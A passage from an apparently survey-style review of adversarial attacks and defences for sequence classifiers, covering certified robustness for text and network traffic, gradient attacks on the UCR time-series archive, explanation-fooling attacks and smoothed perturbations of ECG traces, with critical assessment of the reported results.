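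Tests of the method used four text collections, including film reviews and spam. The method increased the average certified radius by more than 50% compared with a fixed rate and with a method that covers only substitutions, and it lost at most two percentage points of clean accuracy. The reported number of sequences covered by a typical certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. Only four or five more edits are enough to account for that increase, because one substitution in a text of 200 words with a vocabulary of 50,000 can produce about ten million different texts.

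In text, a guarantee can also cover edits that change the correct answer. "He likes cats" and "He hates cats" differ by one word, so a sentiment classifier certified to give the same output after any one-word change must misclassify one of them.

In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) calculated how much one edit can change the output of a convolutional network, and trained the network to keep that amount small. Their method doesn't use random copies. If r edits can't remove the winning label's lead, the answer is safe against r edits. This check takes one pass through the network and is about 10,000 times faster than earlier verification methods. On a collection of news articles, however, the certified accuracy was only 38.8% for one edit and 13.9% for two.

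### Network traffic

Network traffic combines the problems of signals and events, because an attacker can pad or delay a packet or insert a dummy one. RS-Del handles insertions, but delaying every packet by a millisecond changes every item in the sequence, so the edit distance equals the sequence's length. Gaussian noise suits small delays but not insertions.

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) avoided variable length by summarising each connection as a fixed list of features, which a language model then classified. It added Gaussian noise only to the 14 to 27 features that an attacker can set directly, such as packet sizes. On two collections, certified accuracy was between 55% and 100% when each of these features could change by 5% of its range. On a third, the default training failed, but training on more noisy copies raised certified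 accuracy to 69% for one model and 76% for another.

Some of those features are flags set to 0 or 1, so switching one moves the input by a distance of 1. The median certified radius was between 0.45 and 0.96, depending on the amount of noise, so for a typical connection the guarantee does not cover an attacker who switches a single flag.

In *CertTA*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a certificate that covers padding, delays and dummy packets together. Their method makes random copies of the traffic with the kinds of change an attacker could make, then calculates which combinations of changes cannot alter the verdict. They tested it on two traffic collections with six classifiers, which variously use summary statistics, packet sequences or raw bytes. They found much stronger guarantees than those of RS-Del or *BARS*, an earlier method that shapes the noise to fit the classifier's decision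 boundary, against three attacks that combine several kinds of change. Accuracy on unaltered traffic fell very little.

They also paired the certified classifier with an anomaly detector. The guarantee covers small changes, and the detector can catch larger ones because they make the traffic look unusual. The combination stopped a consistently high share of attacks of different strengths. The same pairing might help against malware with megabytes of appended data, but harmless installers can also carry that much, so the detector could raise many false alarms.

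## Gradient attacks on the public archive of time series

FGSM and PGD need adapting for logs, malware traces and bank records, but they work almost unchanged on measured signals. Researchers have tested such attacks mainly on the UCR archive, a public collection of labelled time series from the University of California, Riverside. Each dataset is already split into training and test series, so teams can compare their attacks and defences on the same data.

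The archive had 85 datasets when researchers first attacked it as a whole, and has had 128 since 2018. They include light spectra of food, engine noise, household electricity use, heart traces and some simulated patterns. Each series is a single sequence of numbers with one label. Most series come rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so changing a value by 0.1 usually shifts it by a tenth of the series' standard deviation.

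### The first attacks on the whole archive

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues trained their nine-layer convolutional network, a ResNet, on each of the 85 datasets and attacked it with FGSM and the basic iterative method (BIM). Neither attack could change any value by more than 0.1. BIM takes many small FGSM steps and clips the series back to that limit after each one, so it is essentially PGD without the random starting point. The researchers knew of only one earlier attack on time series classifiers, which covered a single simulated dataset.

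The table shows how far accuracy fell, in percentage points, for the archive as a whole and for some of the datasets they discussed.

| Dataset | What the network has to tell apart | Drop under FGSM | Drop under BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 85 | | 43.2 | 56.9 |
| Beef | Pure beef and beef mixed with offal | 56.7 | 66.7 |
| FordA | Engine noise with and without a certain fault | 57.9 | 70.2 |
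| SmallKitchenAppliances | Kettles, microwaves and toasters | 38.4 | 57.0 |

The paper gives these drops as percentages, but they are almost certainly percentage points, because Beef has 30 test series and 56.7% and 66.7% match 17 and 20 of them.

BIM was more effective than FGSM across the archive, and the gap widened as the perturbation budget grew. On FordA, larger budgets let BIM bring accuracy almost to zero, while FGSM stopped working well. FGSM takes only one large step, so it can overshoot the region where the network makes the wrong decision.

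Some datasets resisted both attacks. Three of the archive's six simulated datasets were among the six hardest to attack. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggested that people had designed these patterns to look different from each other, so a change too small to see could not turn one into another. The shortest series, each with 24 readings of Italian electricity demand, were the second hardest to attack, and fooling the network on one of them took a budget of 0.3.

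To test transfer, the researchers gave the altered series to a second network, the fully convolutional network (FCN). Its accuracy fell by 38.2 points on the FGSM examples and 42.8 on the BIM examples. FGSM kept almost nine tenths of its effect and BIM about three quarters, which suggests that BIM fits its changes more closely to the network it attacks. This was an easy test of transfer, though, because both networks were trained on the same series and use filters 8, 5 and 3 values long.

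### Attacking a classifier that has no gradient

Many older time series classifiers are not neural networks. A standard one uses dynamic time warping (DTW) to compare a new series with every training series, then assigns it the label of the closest match. Gradient attacks cannot work on it directly because it looks up an answer instead of computing one from adjustable weights.

Karim, Majumdar and Darabi (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Time Series*, got around this by attacking a copy. They chose 42 of the archive's datasets, mainly sensor readings and medical signals, where an attack might be a security concern. Their black-box attack works much like Hu and Tan's attack on malware detectors. The attacker trains a substitute, called the student, to reproduce the target's labels on series the target never trained on, then trains a generator to alter series so that the student mislabels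 them. This generator also receives the student's gradient.

The generator learns to minimise

L = β·Lₓ + L_y

where Lₓ measures how much the series has changed, L_y measures how far the student's answer is from the one the attacker wants, and β sets the balance between them. The attacker does not ask for complete confidence in the wrong label. Instead, the wanted label gets 1.5 times the highest probability, and the attacker rescales the list so that it adds up to 1. If the student's probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 and the attacker wants the first label, the goal becomes roughly 0.48, 0.32 and 0.19. The other labels keep their order, which allows a smaller change to the series.

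In the white-box version, the student also learns from the target's probabilities. The DTW classifier doesn't produce probabilities, so Karim and colleagues calculated them from its distances. They found the closest training series for each label and gave labels with shorter distances higher probabilities. If the closest "faulty" series is at distance 1 and the closest "sound" series is at distance 2, "faulty" gets a probability of 73% and "sound" gets 27%.

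A trained generator can alter a new series in a single pass. It also worked on series that neither it nor the student model had seen. The researchers pointed out that a small portable device could run such an attack.

The researchers reported finding adversarial examples on all 42 datasets, but they counted successes without giving success rates, so it is hard to judge how vulnerable each classifier is. Black-box attacks on an FCN produced 761 adversarial examples on one engine dataset and three on a dataset of car outlines. On another dataset, most of the attacks produced none until the researchers chose a different target label. The white-box attack on the FCN clearly found the most adversarial examples. But the paper states in one place that black-box attacks on the FCN found more than the attacks on DTW, and in another that they found the fewest. It is therefore unclear whether DTW is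 harder than the FCN to fool with attacks developed on a copy of the classifier.

The changes were also much larger than in the 2019 ResNet tests. If no value can move by more than 0.1, the mean squared change cannot exceed 0.01. In the black-box attack on the FCN, the mean squared change on FordA was 0.113, or a typical change of about 0.34 per value. Attacks that allow changes this large are hard to compare with attacks that keep to a fixed budget.

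### Why the noise looks like a sawtooth

An image can absorb small changes to many pixels without looking different. A time series is usually drawn as a line, where the same kind of change shows up as a zigzag. In the four-step example with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1), FGSM adds

(0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)

which is a small sawtooth. The change jumps from one extreme to the other wherever the gradient's sign differs between neighbouring values. Clipping has a similar effect in BIM, because values that reach the limit stay there. A smaller budget makes the teeth less visible but also lowers the success rate.

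Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Time series adversarial attacks*, which appeared in a journal issue in 2025, designed an attack that discourages these jumps. It looks for the perturbation r that minimises

−μ·D(f(x), f(x + r)) + α·‖r‖ + λ·Σ|rᵢ − rᵢ₊₁|

The first term rewards a large difference D between the network's original probabilities and its new ones. The second penalises the Euclidean length of the perturbation, and the third penalises every jump between neighbouring values. The sawtooth above jumps by 0.2 three times, so the jumps in the third term add up to 0.6. When λ is zero, the method is an ordinary gradient attack, which the researchers called GM. The version with the third term is the smooth gradient method, or SGM.

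Requiring the attacker's changes to be smooth makes it harder to fool a network. The attacker can only use patterns that stay fairly steady from one value to the next, and some networks may hardly respond to them. For example, raising every value by the same amount is the smoothest possible change, but with the weights (1, −1, 1, −1) it does not change the score.

Pialla and colleagues tested the attacks on all 128 datasets against InceptionTime, a convolutional classifier that was the most accurate deep network on the archive in 2019. GM had a higher success rate than SGM on almost every dataset. SGM did about as well as BIM overall and usually changed the series less. It worked worst on smooth series and on datasets whose classes were clearly distinct, and increasing λ reduced its success rate further.

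They also showed that a larger change can be harder to see. On one series from the Beef dataset, SGM's perturbation had the greatest Euclidean length of any attack, yet it was the only one they could not see in the plot. Their evidence that the changes are hard to see is a handful of such plots and a formula that measures how sharply a series bends. They did not test whether people who had not seen the originals could pick out the altered series. Other researchers have smoothed changes to heart traces to make them harder to see.

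### Did the true label stay the same?

It is easy to see that an altered photograph of a stop sign still shows a stop sign, but few people can identify a type of meat from its spectrum. To test whether altered series still belonged to their original classes, Pialla and colleagues ran a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping (DTW) on original and altered series from about 22 datasets. On most datasets, the classifier gave the majority of series the same label before and after the attack. On three, it put every altered series into a single class, and the researchers concluded that the true class had changed.

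This is weak evidence either way. A DTW classifier can also make mistakes, as Karim's team had shown, and when every series in a dataset moves to the same class, the cause may be a data-processing problem. A separate collection of digits written in the air provides better evidence. SGM changed the network's answer on 83% of them, and the examples in the paper are still readable as the original digits.

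### Two defences against smooth changes

Pialla and colleagues first trained a small network to tell altered series from originals. Half the series were altered, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The detector was 62% accurate against BIM, about 56% to 57% against GM and 54.5% against SGM. Smoothing made the attack harder to detect, but the detector did little better than guessing against all three. Fursov and colleagues' detector of added bank transactions did far better, perhaps because it had more data to learn from, as many archive datasets contain only a few dozen series. Pialla and colleagues thought a deeper network would do better.

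The second defence was adversarial training. The researchers doubled each training set by adding SGM versions of its series, then attacked the retrained network with SGM. The attack's success rate fell on 122 of the 128 datasets, reaching zero on 72 of them, and stayed the same on the other six.

Those zeros are weak evidence that the retrained networks are robust. The attack limits its changes through penalties with fixed weights rather than a hard budget, so it can fail because the penalties outweigh the reward for changing the network's answer. An attacker who knew about the retraining could lower α and λ until the attack worked again. The researchers did not report that test, and they did not try BIM or GM against the retrained networks.

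### Five cheap ways to disturb an attack

Adversarial training with PGD takes a lot of computing time. In *Lightweight Defense Against Adversarial Attacks in Time Series Classification*, Han (2025) tested five faster methods based on data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the data. Each method alters the series just before the network reads it, both in training and in use. The results are averages for InceptionTime on the archive.

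| Method | Change to the series | Clean accuracy | Extra training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | None | 82.3% | None |
| Jitter | Adds random noise of up to 1 to about 75% of the values | 77.3% | 7.0% |
| RandomZero | Sets about half of the values to zero | 77.9% | 6.0% |
| SegmentZero | Sets short stretches to zero, about a quarter of the series in total | 75.2% | 14.1% |
| Gaussian noise | Adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 to every value | 75.9% | 7.1% |
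| Smoothing | Averages each value with its neighbours | 81.3% | 13.4% |

In the summary, Han highlights that even SegmentZero, the most demanding of these methods, needs only 14.07% more computation than an undefended network. But Han published no robust accuracy for any of the five methods on its own, so the protection each one provides is unknown. SegmentZero also reduced clean accuracy by seven percentage points.

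Han published robust accuracy for two combinations of the five methods. One picks a method at random, or none, each time the network runs. The other averages the outputs of six separately trained networks, one for each method and one without any. The comparison also included defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the softened probabilities produced by a first. Attackers had already broken that defence on images.

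The tests of these defences used six white-box attacks, all with a budget of 0.1: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Pialla's GM, SWAP and Carlini–Wagner. SWAP tries to make the second most likely label slightly more likely than the first, and Carlini–Wagner searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Training time is a multiple of the undefended network's, and the other figures are accuracy in percent.

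| Test | No defence | PGD adversarial training | Random choice | Distillation | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered series | 82.3 | 80.7 | 62.1 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| FGSM | 48.6 | 57.9 | 58.9 | 48.0 | 62.9 |
| BIM | 45.3 | 57.7 | 53.9 | 48.3 | 54.3 |
| GM | 47.8 | 55.6 | 54.2 | 57.9 | 56.1 |
| SWAP | 46.3 | 50.9 | 57.3 | 58.0 | 58.1 |
| PGD | 43.7 | 53.8 | 54.3 | 45.7 | 55.9 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 44.6 | 52.0 | 53.2 | 57.1 | 57.2 |
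| Training time | 1 | 22 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 6.5 |

The ensemble beat adversarial training against every attack except BIM and took less than a third as long to train. It was also the only defence that raised accuracy on unaltered series. With a second network, ResNet18, and fewer datasets, it beat adversarial training against all six attacks.

Against PGD, the ensemble was a modest 12 points more accurate than the undefended network and two points more accurate than the adversarially trained one. It also used six networks, while each of the others was a single network. Averaging several networks usually improves accuracy by itself. Han did not report results for six ordinary networks or six adversarially trained ones, so readers can't tell how much of the gain comes from the augmentation.

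Han's adversarially trained network still made errors on 46% of series under PGD, the same attack used to generate its training examples. The defence Pialla tested reduced a weaker attack's success rate to zero on 72 datasets, but it may do no better against PGD.

### What an adaptive attacker would do

Han did not report an adaptive attack, and the reasoning behind the defences shows why one is needed. If the attacker calculates the gradient while the defence zeroes one random half of the values, the defence will zero a different half when the network classifies the altered series, and the change will no longer point in the most damaging direction. Han's theoretical argument for the defences relies on this mismatch, and the paper describes the random choice between methods as a way to disrupt gradient tracking.

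Athalye and colleagues overcame such defences on images by averaging the gradient over many random draws. This should also work against all four of Han's random methods and the random choice between them. Smoothing contains no randomness, so the attacker can differentiate through it directly. Against the ensemble, the attacker would also average over the six networks. PGD has a slight averaging effect because its many steps use many random draws, but it is a weaker test than averaging at every step.

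The 2026 survey reports that the robust accuracy of lightweight augmentation falls from 58% to 35% under an adaptive attack. This is weak evidence, because the survey calls these results preliminary and does not describe the experiment behind them. It also lists a clean accuracy of 92%, well above the 83.9% that Han reported for the ensemble.

*Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) develops a certified method for time series. According to the survey, the method has a certified accuracy of 65 to 75% on archive datasets within a Euclidean radius of 0.5, but loses 15 to 25% of clean accuracy.

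That radius is small compared with the attacks on the archive. If every value in a series of n steps moves by 0.1, the Euclidean length of the change is 0.1·√n. That length reaches 0.5 at 25 steps, so the guarantee would cover the full attack on the 24 readings of Italian electricity demand. The same attack on a FordA series, which has 500 steps, has a length of about 2.2.

### Fooling the explanation as well

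People who use a classifier for important decisions often want to know why it chose a label. An explainer gives each point in the series an importance score, so that a doctor or engineer can see which part of the signal the classifier relied on. Explainers might also help to catch attacks. If a heart trace gets a new label and the highlighted region jumps from one beat to points scattered across the trace, something is probably wrong.

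In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can pass this check. Their attack, TSEF, makes the classifier give a wrong label of the attacker's choice while the explainer keeps highlighting the region that supported the original label.

Ordinary gradient attacks are bad at keeping the explanation focused on the intended region because they change almost every point. Wang and colleagues proved that, under certain technical conditions, a one-step attack raises the total importance outside that region by at least an amount proportional to the number of points there. In a long series, even small increases at each point add up, and the explanation becomes diffuse.

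TSEF avoids this by deciding separately where and how to change the series:

1. It searches for the parts of the series whose removal would do most to produce both the wrong label and the desired explanation. Penalties keep the selection small and favour connected stretches over scattered points.
2. It converts the selected stretches into frequencies and strengthens or weakens each frequency. It then converts them back and scales the change to fit the budget.

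The second step alters a whole rhythm or trend at once, so it does not leave the isolated jumps that point-by-point changes produce.

The researchers scored how closely the highlighted region matched the intended one. The score reaches 1 when every point in the intended region ranks above every point outside it. On a simulated dataset, PGD and TSEF forced the chosen label almost equally often, in 84.6% and 84.8% of cases, but PGD's explanations scored 0.26 and TSEF's scored 0.85. On a harder simulated dataset, the explanations scored 0.48 for PGD and 0.66 for TSEF. On heart traces, TSEF forced the chosen label in 95.1% of cases, about as often as PGD, and its explanations matched the intended region better.

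An unchanged explanation is therefore poor evidence that nobody has tampered with a series. The check can still catch an attacker who uses PGD and ignores the explainer, but it offers little protection against an adaptive attack such as TSEF, which takes the explainer into account.

The attack requires full knowledge of the classifier and the explainer. Its perturbation budget is a tenth of the series' range instead of a fixed 0.1, so it allows changes of up to 0.4 in a normalised series that runs from −2 to 2, four times the usual budget on the archive. The tests used six other datasets, three of them simulated, so the success rates cannot be compared with the archive results.

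An explainer also shows only which part of the signal the classifier relied on. A person who judges that part independently may still disagree with the wrong label. The safeguard is weakest when the reviewer, or an automatic monitor, checks only that the highlighted region looks familiar.

### How far the archive results generalise

The archive is good for ranking attacks. BIM's advantage over FGSM held across 85 very different datasets and is unlikely to be chance. How far accuracy would drop in any one application is much less certain, partly because many test sets are small. On Beef, each misclassified test series lowers accuracy by 3.3 percentage points, yet Beef counts as much towards the archive average as a dataset with thousands of series.

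Normalisation makes the attacker's job look simpler than it is. In a working system, the attacker usually alters the raw signal, and the software normalises it afterwards. Any change that affects the mean or the standard deviation then shifts or rescales every value, including those the attacker left alone. A budget of 0.1 standard deviations is also a smaller voltage in a weak signal than in a strong one, and the sensor's own noise might exceed it. The attacks start from a complete, neatly cut series, which an attacker on a live signal would not have.

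Most archive tasks also lack a plausible attacker. Nobody gains by making a computer mistake winter electricity demand for summer demand. Ismail Fawaz and colleagues suggested some motives, such as passing off cheap Robusta coffee as the more valuable Arabica. On that dataset, FGSM cut accuracy from 100% to 50%. But a fraudster who can edit the recorded spectrum of a Robusta sample could replace it with a genuine Arabica spectrum, which would fool any classifier. Small perturbations matter when the attacker can influence a signal but not replace it, or when somebody would notice the replacement, and the archive tests include neither condition.

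This problem is common in research on attacks against sequential data. The 2026 survey scored the realism of each paper's assumptions about the attacker from 1 to 3, where 1 means direct and unrestricted access to the model's input and 3 means a physical test. The average was 1.7, the lowest of its four quality scores. It also grouped the studies by how their researchers had tested them:

| Type of test | Studies | Reported success rates |
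|---|---|---|
| Digital only | 89 | 85–98% |
| Digital, with physical limits | 21 | 75–92% |
| Hardware in a laboratory | 12 | 65–90% |
| Field test | 5 | 70–97% |

These counts are approximate at best. They add up to all 127 papers, although the survey classifies 15 of those as work on defences. The survey also makes mistakes about individual papers, such as misidentifying the smoothing technique that Pialla's team used. The overall pattern is still believable, since altering a file is much easier than altering a physical signal.

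The field tests that the survey describes had high success rates, but they involved radar, where an attacker can place reflective objects in front of the sensor, so they do not show that attacks become easier outside the laboratory. For body-worn motion sensors, the survey found no peer-reviewed test on real hardware, though it cites a digital FGSM attack that cut a network's accuracy from 95.1% to 3.4%. It also cites digital attacks that made forecasts from pre-trained models less accurate, including TimeGPT and general language models such as GPT-4.

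## Heart traces altered without a cardiologist noticing

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. A normal beat has a small bump called the P wave, a sharp spike called the QRS complex, and a broader bump called the T wave. In atrial fibrillation (AF), a common irregular rhythm that can lead to strokes, the P waves disappear and the spikes come at uneven intervals. Smartwatches and small monitors now record far more traces than cardiologists have time to read, so neural networks do much of the reading.

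Heart-trace classification has plausible attackers, unlike most tasks in the UCR archive. *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2019; not the Han who tested lightweight defences on the archive) mentions people who want to falsify insurance claims, bias a clinical trial or interfere with a pacemaker. *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* (Wiedeman and Wang, 2024) describes dishonest clinics that choose diagnoses for profit. If insurers start to ask for an algorithm to confirm diagnoses, malware could alter each trace just before the classifier reads it.

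Such an attacker could also substitute a trace from somebody who has the disease, but this is easier to catch. *ECGadv* (2019), another early paper on attacking ECG classifiers, points out that heart traces are often distinctive enough to identify a person, so a system can compare a new trace with the patient's earlier ones. A slightly altered trace of the patient's own would still match.

### Smoothing the perturbation

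Han and colleagues used 8,528 single-lead recordings (one electrical view of the heart) from a public 2017 competition. Each lasts between 9 seconds and about a minute. The labels are normal (5,076 recordings), AF (758), another rhythm (2,415) and too noisy to read (279). The researchers trained a 13-layer convolutional network from the competition on 90% of the recordings. Its accuracy on the rest was 0.88.

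Ordinary PGD leaves small square steps in a heart trace that no heart would produce. Pialla's team later discouraged such jumps on the archive with a penalty. Han and colleagues built the smoothness into the perturbation itself. Their attacker adjusts a raw perturbation θ but adds only a smoothed version of it to the trace:

x′(θ) = x + (1/5) · Σᵢ θ ⊛ K(sᵢ, σᵢ)

The sign ⊛ stands for convolution, which here replaces each value of θ with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. K(s, σ) is a Gaussian kernel, a list of s weights that add up to 1 and follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The attack averages the results from five kernels, which are 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 readings wide and have standard deviations of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. The recordings have 300 readings per second, so the widest kernel covers 63 milliseconds.

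The attack, known as smooth adversarial perturbation or SAP, then runs PGD on θ instead of on the trace:

θ ← clip( θ + α · sign(∇_θ L(f(x′(θ)), y)) )

Here f is the network, and the clipping keeps every value of θ between −10 and 10. The attacker takes 20 steps of ordinary PGD to get a starting point, then 40 steps using the update above, all with step size α = 1.

These kernels almost erase a sawtooth. If θ alternates between +10 and −10, the smoothed version alternates by only about 0.4. If θ stays at +10 for a longer stretch, smoothing preserves the full change. Smoothing a finished PGD perturbation could therefore remove much of its effect. SAP calculates the gradient through the smoothing, so it finds changes that remain after smoothing.

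Since smoothing only averages, no reading moves by more than 10 units, a limit that *SCAR* (Jia and Liao, 2025) gives as 10 microvolts. Standard ECG paper shows one millivolt as a height of 10 millimetres, so the trace moves by at most a tenth of a millimetre.

### Results for the network and two clinicians

For AF traces, the attacker aimed for the label "normal", because a missed diagnosis leaves the patient at risk. For all other traces, any wrong label counted as a success. SAP changed the label of 74% of the test traces that the network had classified correctly.

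Han and colleagues then gave two tests to a medical specialist and a specialist in the heart's electrical system. In one, the clinicians looked at 250 pairs, each with an original trace and its altered version, and judged whether both belonged to the same class. On average, they put both traces in the same class for 246.5 pairs (98.6%). This is better evidence that the alterations left the true label unchanged than the archive studies offered, since Pialla's team had to rely mostly on a second classifier. But seeing the two traces together may have encouraged the clinicians to answer "same". Asking them to diagnose each altered trace on its own would have been a stricter test.

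In the other test, the clinicians had to pick out the altered trace. They identified 95% of the ordinary PGD examples and 62% of the smooth ones, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If they guessed whenever they saw no difference, they could see a difference in about 90% of the PGD examples and 24% of the smooth ones.

The smooth changes were hard to see but not quite invisible. The heart specialist was right 65% of the time and the other clinician 59%. Someone guessing on 100 pairs would get 65 or more right only about once in 500 attempts. The journal version, *Deep learning models for electrocardiograms are susceptible to adversarial attack* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2020), calls the altered traces invisible to expert evaluation, which is slightly too strong. But a doctor at work has no original to compare with, and would probably notice less than these two did.

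The main figures are the same in both versions. Healio's *Safety, reliability crucial in AI development for ECG readings* (2020) gives the journal's misdiagnosis rate as 74%. Medical Xpress' *Deep learning electrocardiogram devices found to be susceptible to adversarial attack* (2020) repeats that rate and the 1.4% of traces that the clinicians placed in a different class. It wrongly describes the 74% as normal traces mistaken for atrial fibrillation, but the figure covers all four classes.

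Han and colleagues also tested whether their adversarial examples were fragile. They made 1,000 versions of one altered trace, each time adding a little random noise to the perturbation and smoothing it again. The network misclassified all of them. The same procedure produced new adversarial examples for 87.6% of the traces on which the attack had succeeded. The network also misclassified traces made by joining the left part of one version to the right part of another at a point where the two crossed. An attacker therefore doesn't need one exact pattern, and adding a little noise of this kind before classifying a trace would probably not undo the attack.

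The attack needs direct access to the digital recording, as the researchers acknowledged, unless the attacker can inject a signal through the monitor's hardware. As a remedy, they proposed keeping a record of where the data came from, with proof that nobody had changed them since the device recorded them. Such proof would stop malware that edits files, whichever classifier the clinic uses.

### Training on altered traces

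Han and colleagues expected adversarial training to protect only against attacks that the defender already knew. Shao, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attack in ECG Classification with Adversarial Distillation Training*, tested it on the same recordings and network design, together with a variant of their own:

1. The defender trains a first network on unaltered traces and their SAP versions, giving both equal weight.
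2. The defender replaces each training label with the first network's probabilities, such as 80% AF and 20% other rhythm.
3. A second network of the same design learns from these softer labels, again with SAP versions added. Only this network classifies new traces.

The comparison included ordinary defensive distillation, which uses the softer labels without any altered traces, and two penalties applied during training. Jacobian regularisation penalises large gradients, and noise-to-signal regularisation penalises outputs that change a lot when the input changes slightly.

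The researchers tested each defence against traces altered using an undefended network, then against new ones altered using the defended network itself. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. The accuracy drops that Shao and colleagues reported imply a clean accuracy of about 86% to 87% in every row.

| Defence | SAP made on the undefended network | SAP made on the defended network | PGD made on the defended network |
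|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.6 | 42.6 | 39.1 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 76.8 | 42.2 | 38.1 |
| Defensive distillation | 76.8 | 50.8 | 45.8 |
| Noise-to-signal regularisation | 83.6 | 73.4 | 71.0 |
| Adversarial training | 85.5 | 80.4 | 78.6 |
| Adversarial distillation training | 86.3 | 82.7 | 81.2 |

Jacobian regularisation appears to help in the first column but has no effect in the second. Only the attacks on the defended network show how well a defence works when the attacker knows about it. Both kinds of training on altered traces held up well against those attacks, and training on SAP also protected against PGD.

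The new method beat ordinary adversarial training by 2.3 points against SAP. The difference is probably real, because results varied by only about half a point between training runs. But the method trains two networks, and Shao and colleagues did not test ordinary adversarial training with the same extra computing time.

The accuracy figures are probably too high in every row. The researchers copied the AF and noise recordings to balance the classes before they divided the data into training and test sets, so at least a quarter of the test traces would have had an exact copy in the training set. This makes the absolute figures less reliable than the ranking.

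The tests also cover only small changes. When Shao and colleagues raised the PGD budget from 5 to 25, accuracy fell at first and then stayed level. Their attack took 20 steps of size 1, so it couldn't move a reading by more than 20, whatever the budget. Accuracy stayed level because of this limit, so the result doesn't show that the networks resist larger changes.

Shao and colleagues also tried a black-box attack that starts from a trace with the label the attacker wants and moves it towards the original trace. The defended networks correctly classified between 88% and 92% of the resulting traces, but all of these had been made using undefended networks. The attack always ends with a wrong label when it is run against a defended network, so a useful test would measure how large the change has to be. They did not report that.

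### A defence that PGD could not test properly

*Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints* (Chen, Si and colleagues, 2024) combines adversarial training with a modified network. Its final layers compare the features found by the convolutional layers with stored patterns and output the largest difference, so the output cannot change by more than the largest change in any feature. This does not guarantee robustness to small changes in the heart trace, because the convolutional layers can still turn them into large changes in the features.

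On a collection of 12-lead recordings (twelve electrical views of the same heart), clean accuracy was 84.9%. Accuracy under PGD was also 84.9% when each value could move by 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. With the same budget, accuracy fell to 61.3% under a related many-step attack that adds momentum, so that each step continues partly in the direction of earlier ones. The true robust accuracy at this budget can therefore be no higher than 61.3%. Under SAP, accuracy rose to 86.4% as the budget grew to 0.1, which suggests that the attack was not working. Taking the largest difference may be the reason, because the gradient then passes through only one feature at a time and gives PGD little information.

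On a second dataset, which contains single heartbeats, the network's clean accuracy was 92.4%. Its accuracy under PGD was 85.3% with a budget of 0.1 and 23.2% with a budget of 0.3. The paper's summary gives a robustness score of 91.03%, which matches the geometric mean of clean accuracy and average accuracy for budgets up to 0.1 and is not an accuracy under attack. However, Chen and colleagues gave the upper limit as 0.3, and the same calculation with that limit gives about 78%.

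### Ensembles that disagree when they are wrong

A hospital can refer doubtful cases to a doctor, whereas automatic malware filters often have no person to refer them to. Wiedeman and Wang therefore tried to build a classifier whose wrong answers would come with high uncertainty, even if an attacker could still cause those errors.

Each of their ensembles has three networks and averages their probabilities. Since a perturbation made for one network often transfers to others, Wiedeman and Wang used two methods to make the three differ:

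- **Decorrelation** trains the networks one after another and penalises each new one if a linear formula can predict its features from those of an earlier network.
- **Frequency splitting** gives the first network the whole signal, and gives the second and third different frequency bands that add up to the whole.

The uncertainty score measures how much the networks disagree:

U = H(average of the three outputs) − average of the three values of H

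H is entropy, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all labels are equally likely. Suppose two networks give "normal" a probability of 100% and the third gives AF 100%. The average is 67% normal and 33% AF, each network's own entropy is zero, and U is about 0.64. If all three give 100% to the same wrong label, U is zero. It is also zero if all three give each label 50%, so U detects disagreement between the networks but misses uncertainty they share.

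The table shows results on the 2017 competition recordings. The first three columns of figures give accuracy in percent, and the last gives the share of wrong answers that the ensemble marked as uncertain, averaged over all possible thresholds for U.

| Ensemble | Unaltered | SAP, limit 10 | SAP, limit 50 | Uncertain when wrong, limit 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8 | 68.9 | 3.3 | 17% |
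| Decorrelated | 84.4 | 68.5 | 12.1 | 46% |
| Frequency-split | 86.8 | 63.5 | 2.9 | 26% |
| Decorrelated and frequency-split | 85.6 | 67.1 | 3.9 | 67% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4 | 79.5 | 59.2 | 23% |
| Decorrelated and adversarially trained | 80.1 | 77.4 | 62.4 | 10% |

With adversarial training, the ensemble kept more than half of its answers correct at the larger limit, but it rarely marked its errors as uncertain. The decorrelated, frequency-split ensemble got almost every answer wrong but marked two thirds of its errors as uncertain. It also caused more unnecessary referrals. The published figures imply that it marked about 9% of its correct answers on unaltered traces as uncertain, compared with about 5% for the ordinary ensemble.

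A perturbation limit of 50 lets the trace move by up to half a millimetre on ECG paper. Han and colleagues showed clinicians changes of at most a fifth of that size, so nobody knows whether doctors would overlook the larger ones.

At the smaller limit, even the ordinary ensemble lost only about 18% of its correct answers, compared with 74% for Han and colleagues' single network and about half for Shao and colleagues' undefended one. Wiedeman and Wang concluded that several networks are harder to fool than one. That may be true, but their attack was also weaker. It took 20 steps and switched networks after each one, so it attacked each network only about seven times, whereas Han's and Shao's teams used 60 steps on one network.

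Adversarial training reduced clean accuracy much more on the 12-lead recordings, from 80.3% to 58.4%, while the decorrelated, frequency-split ensemble stayed at 80.3%. SAP, with changes limited to 0.05 on a scale from −1 to 1, reduced that ensemble's accuracy to 5.6%, but the ensemble marked 69% of its errors as uncertain. Wiedeman and Wang list results for the adversarially trained ensemble that are identical to the second decimal place under PGD and SAP. This is probably a copying error, so that ensemble's scores under attack are hard to use.

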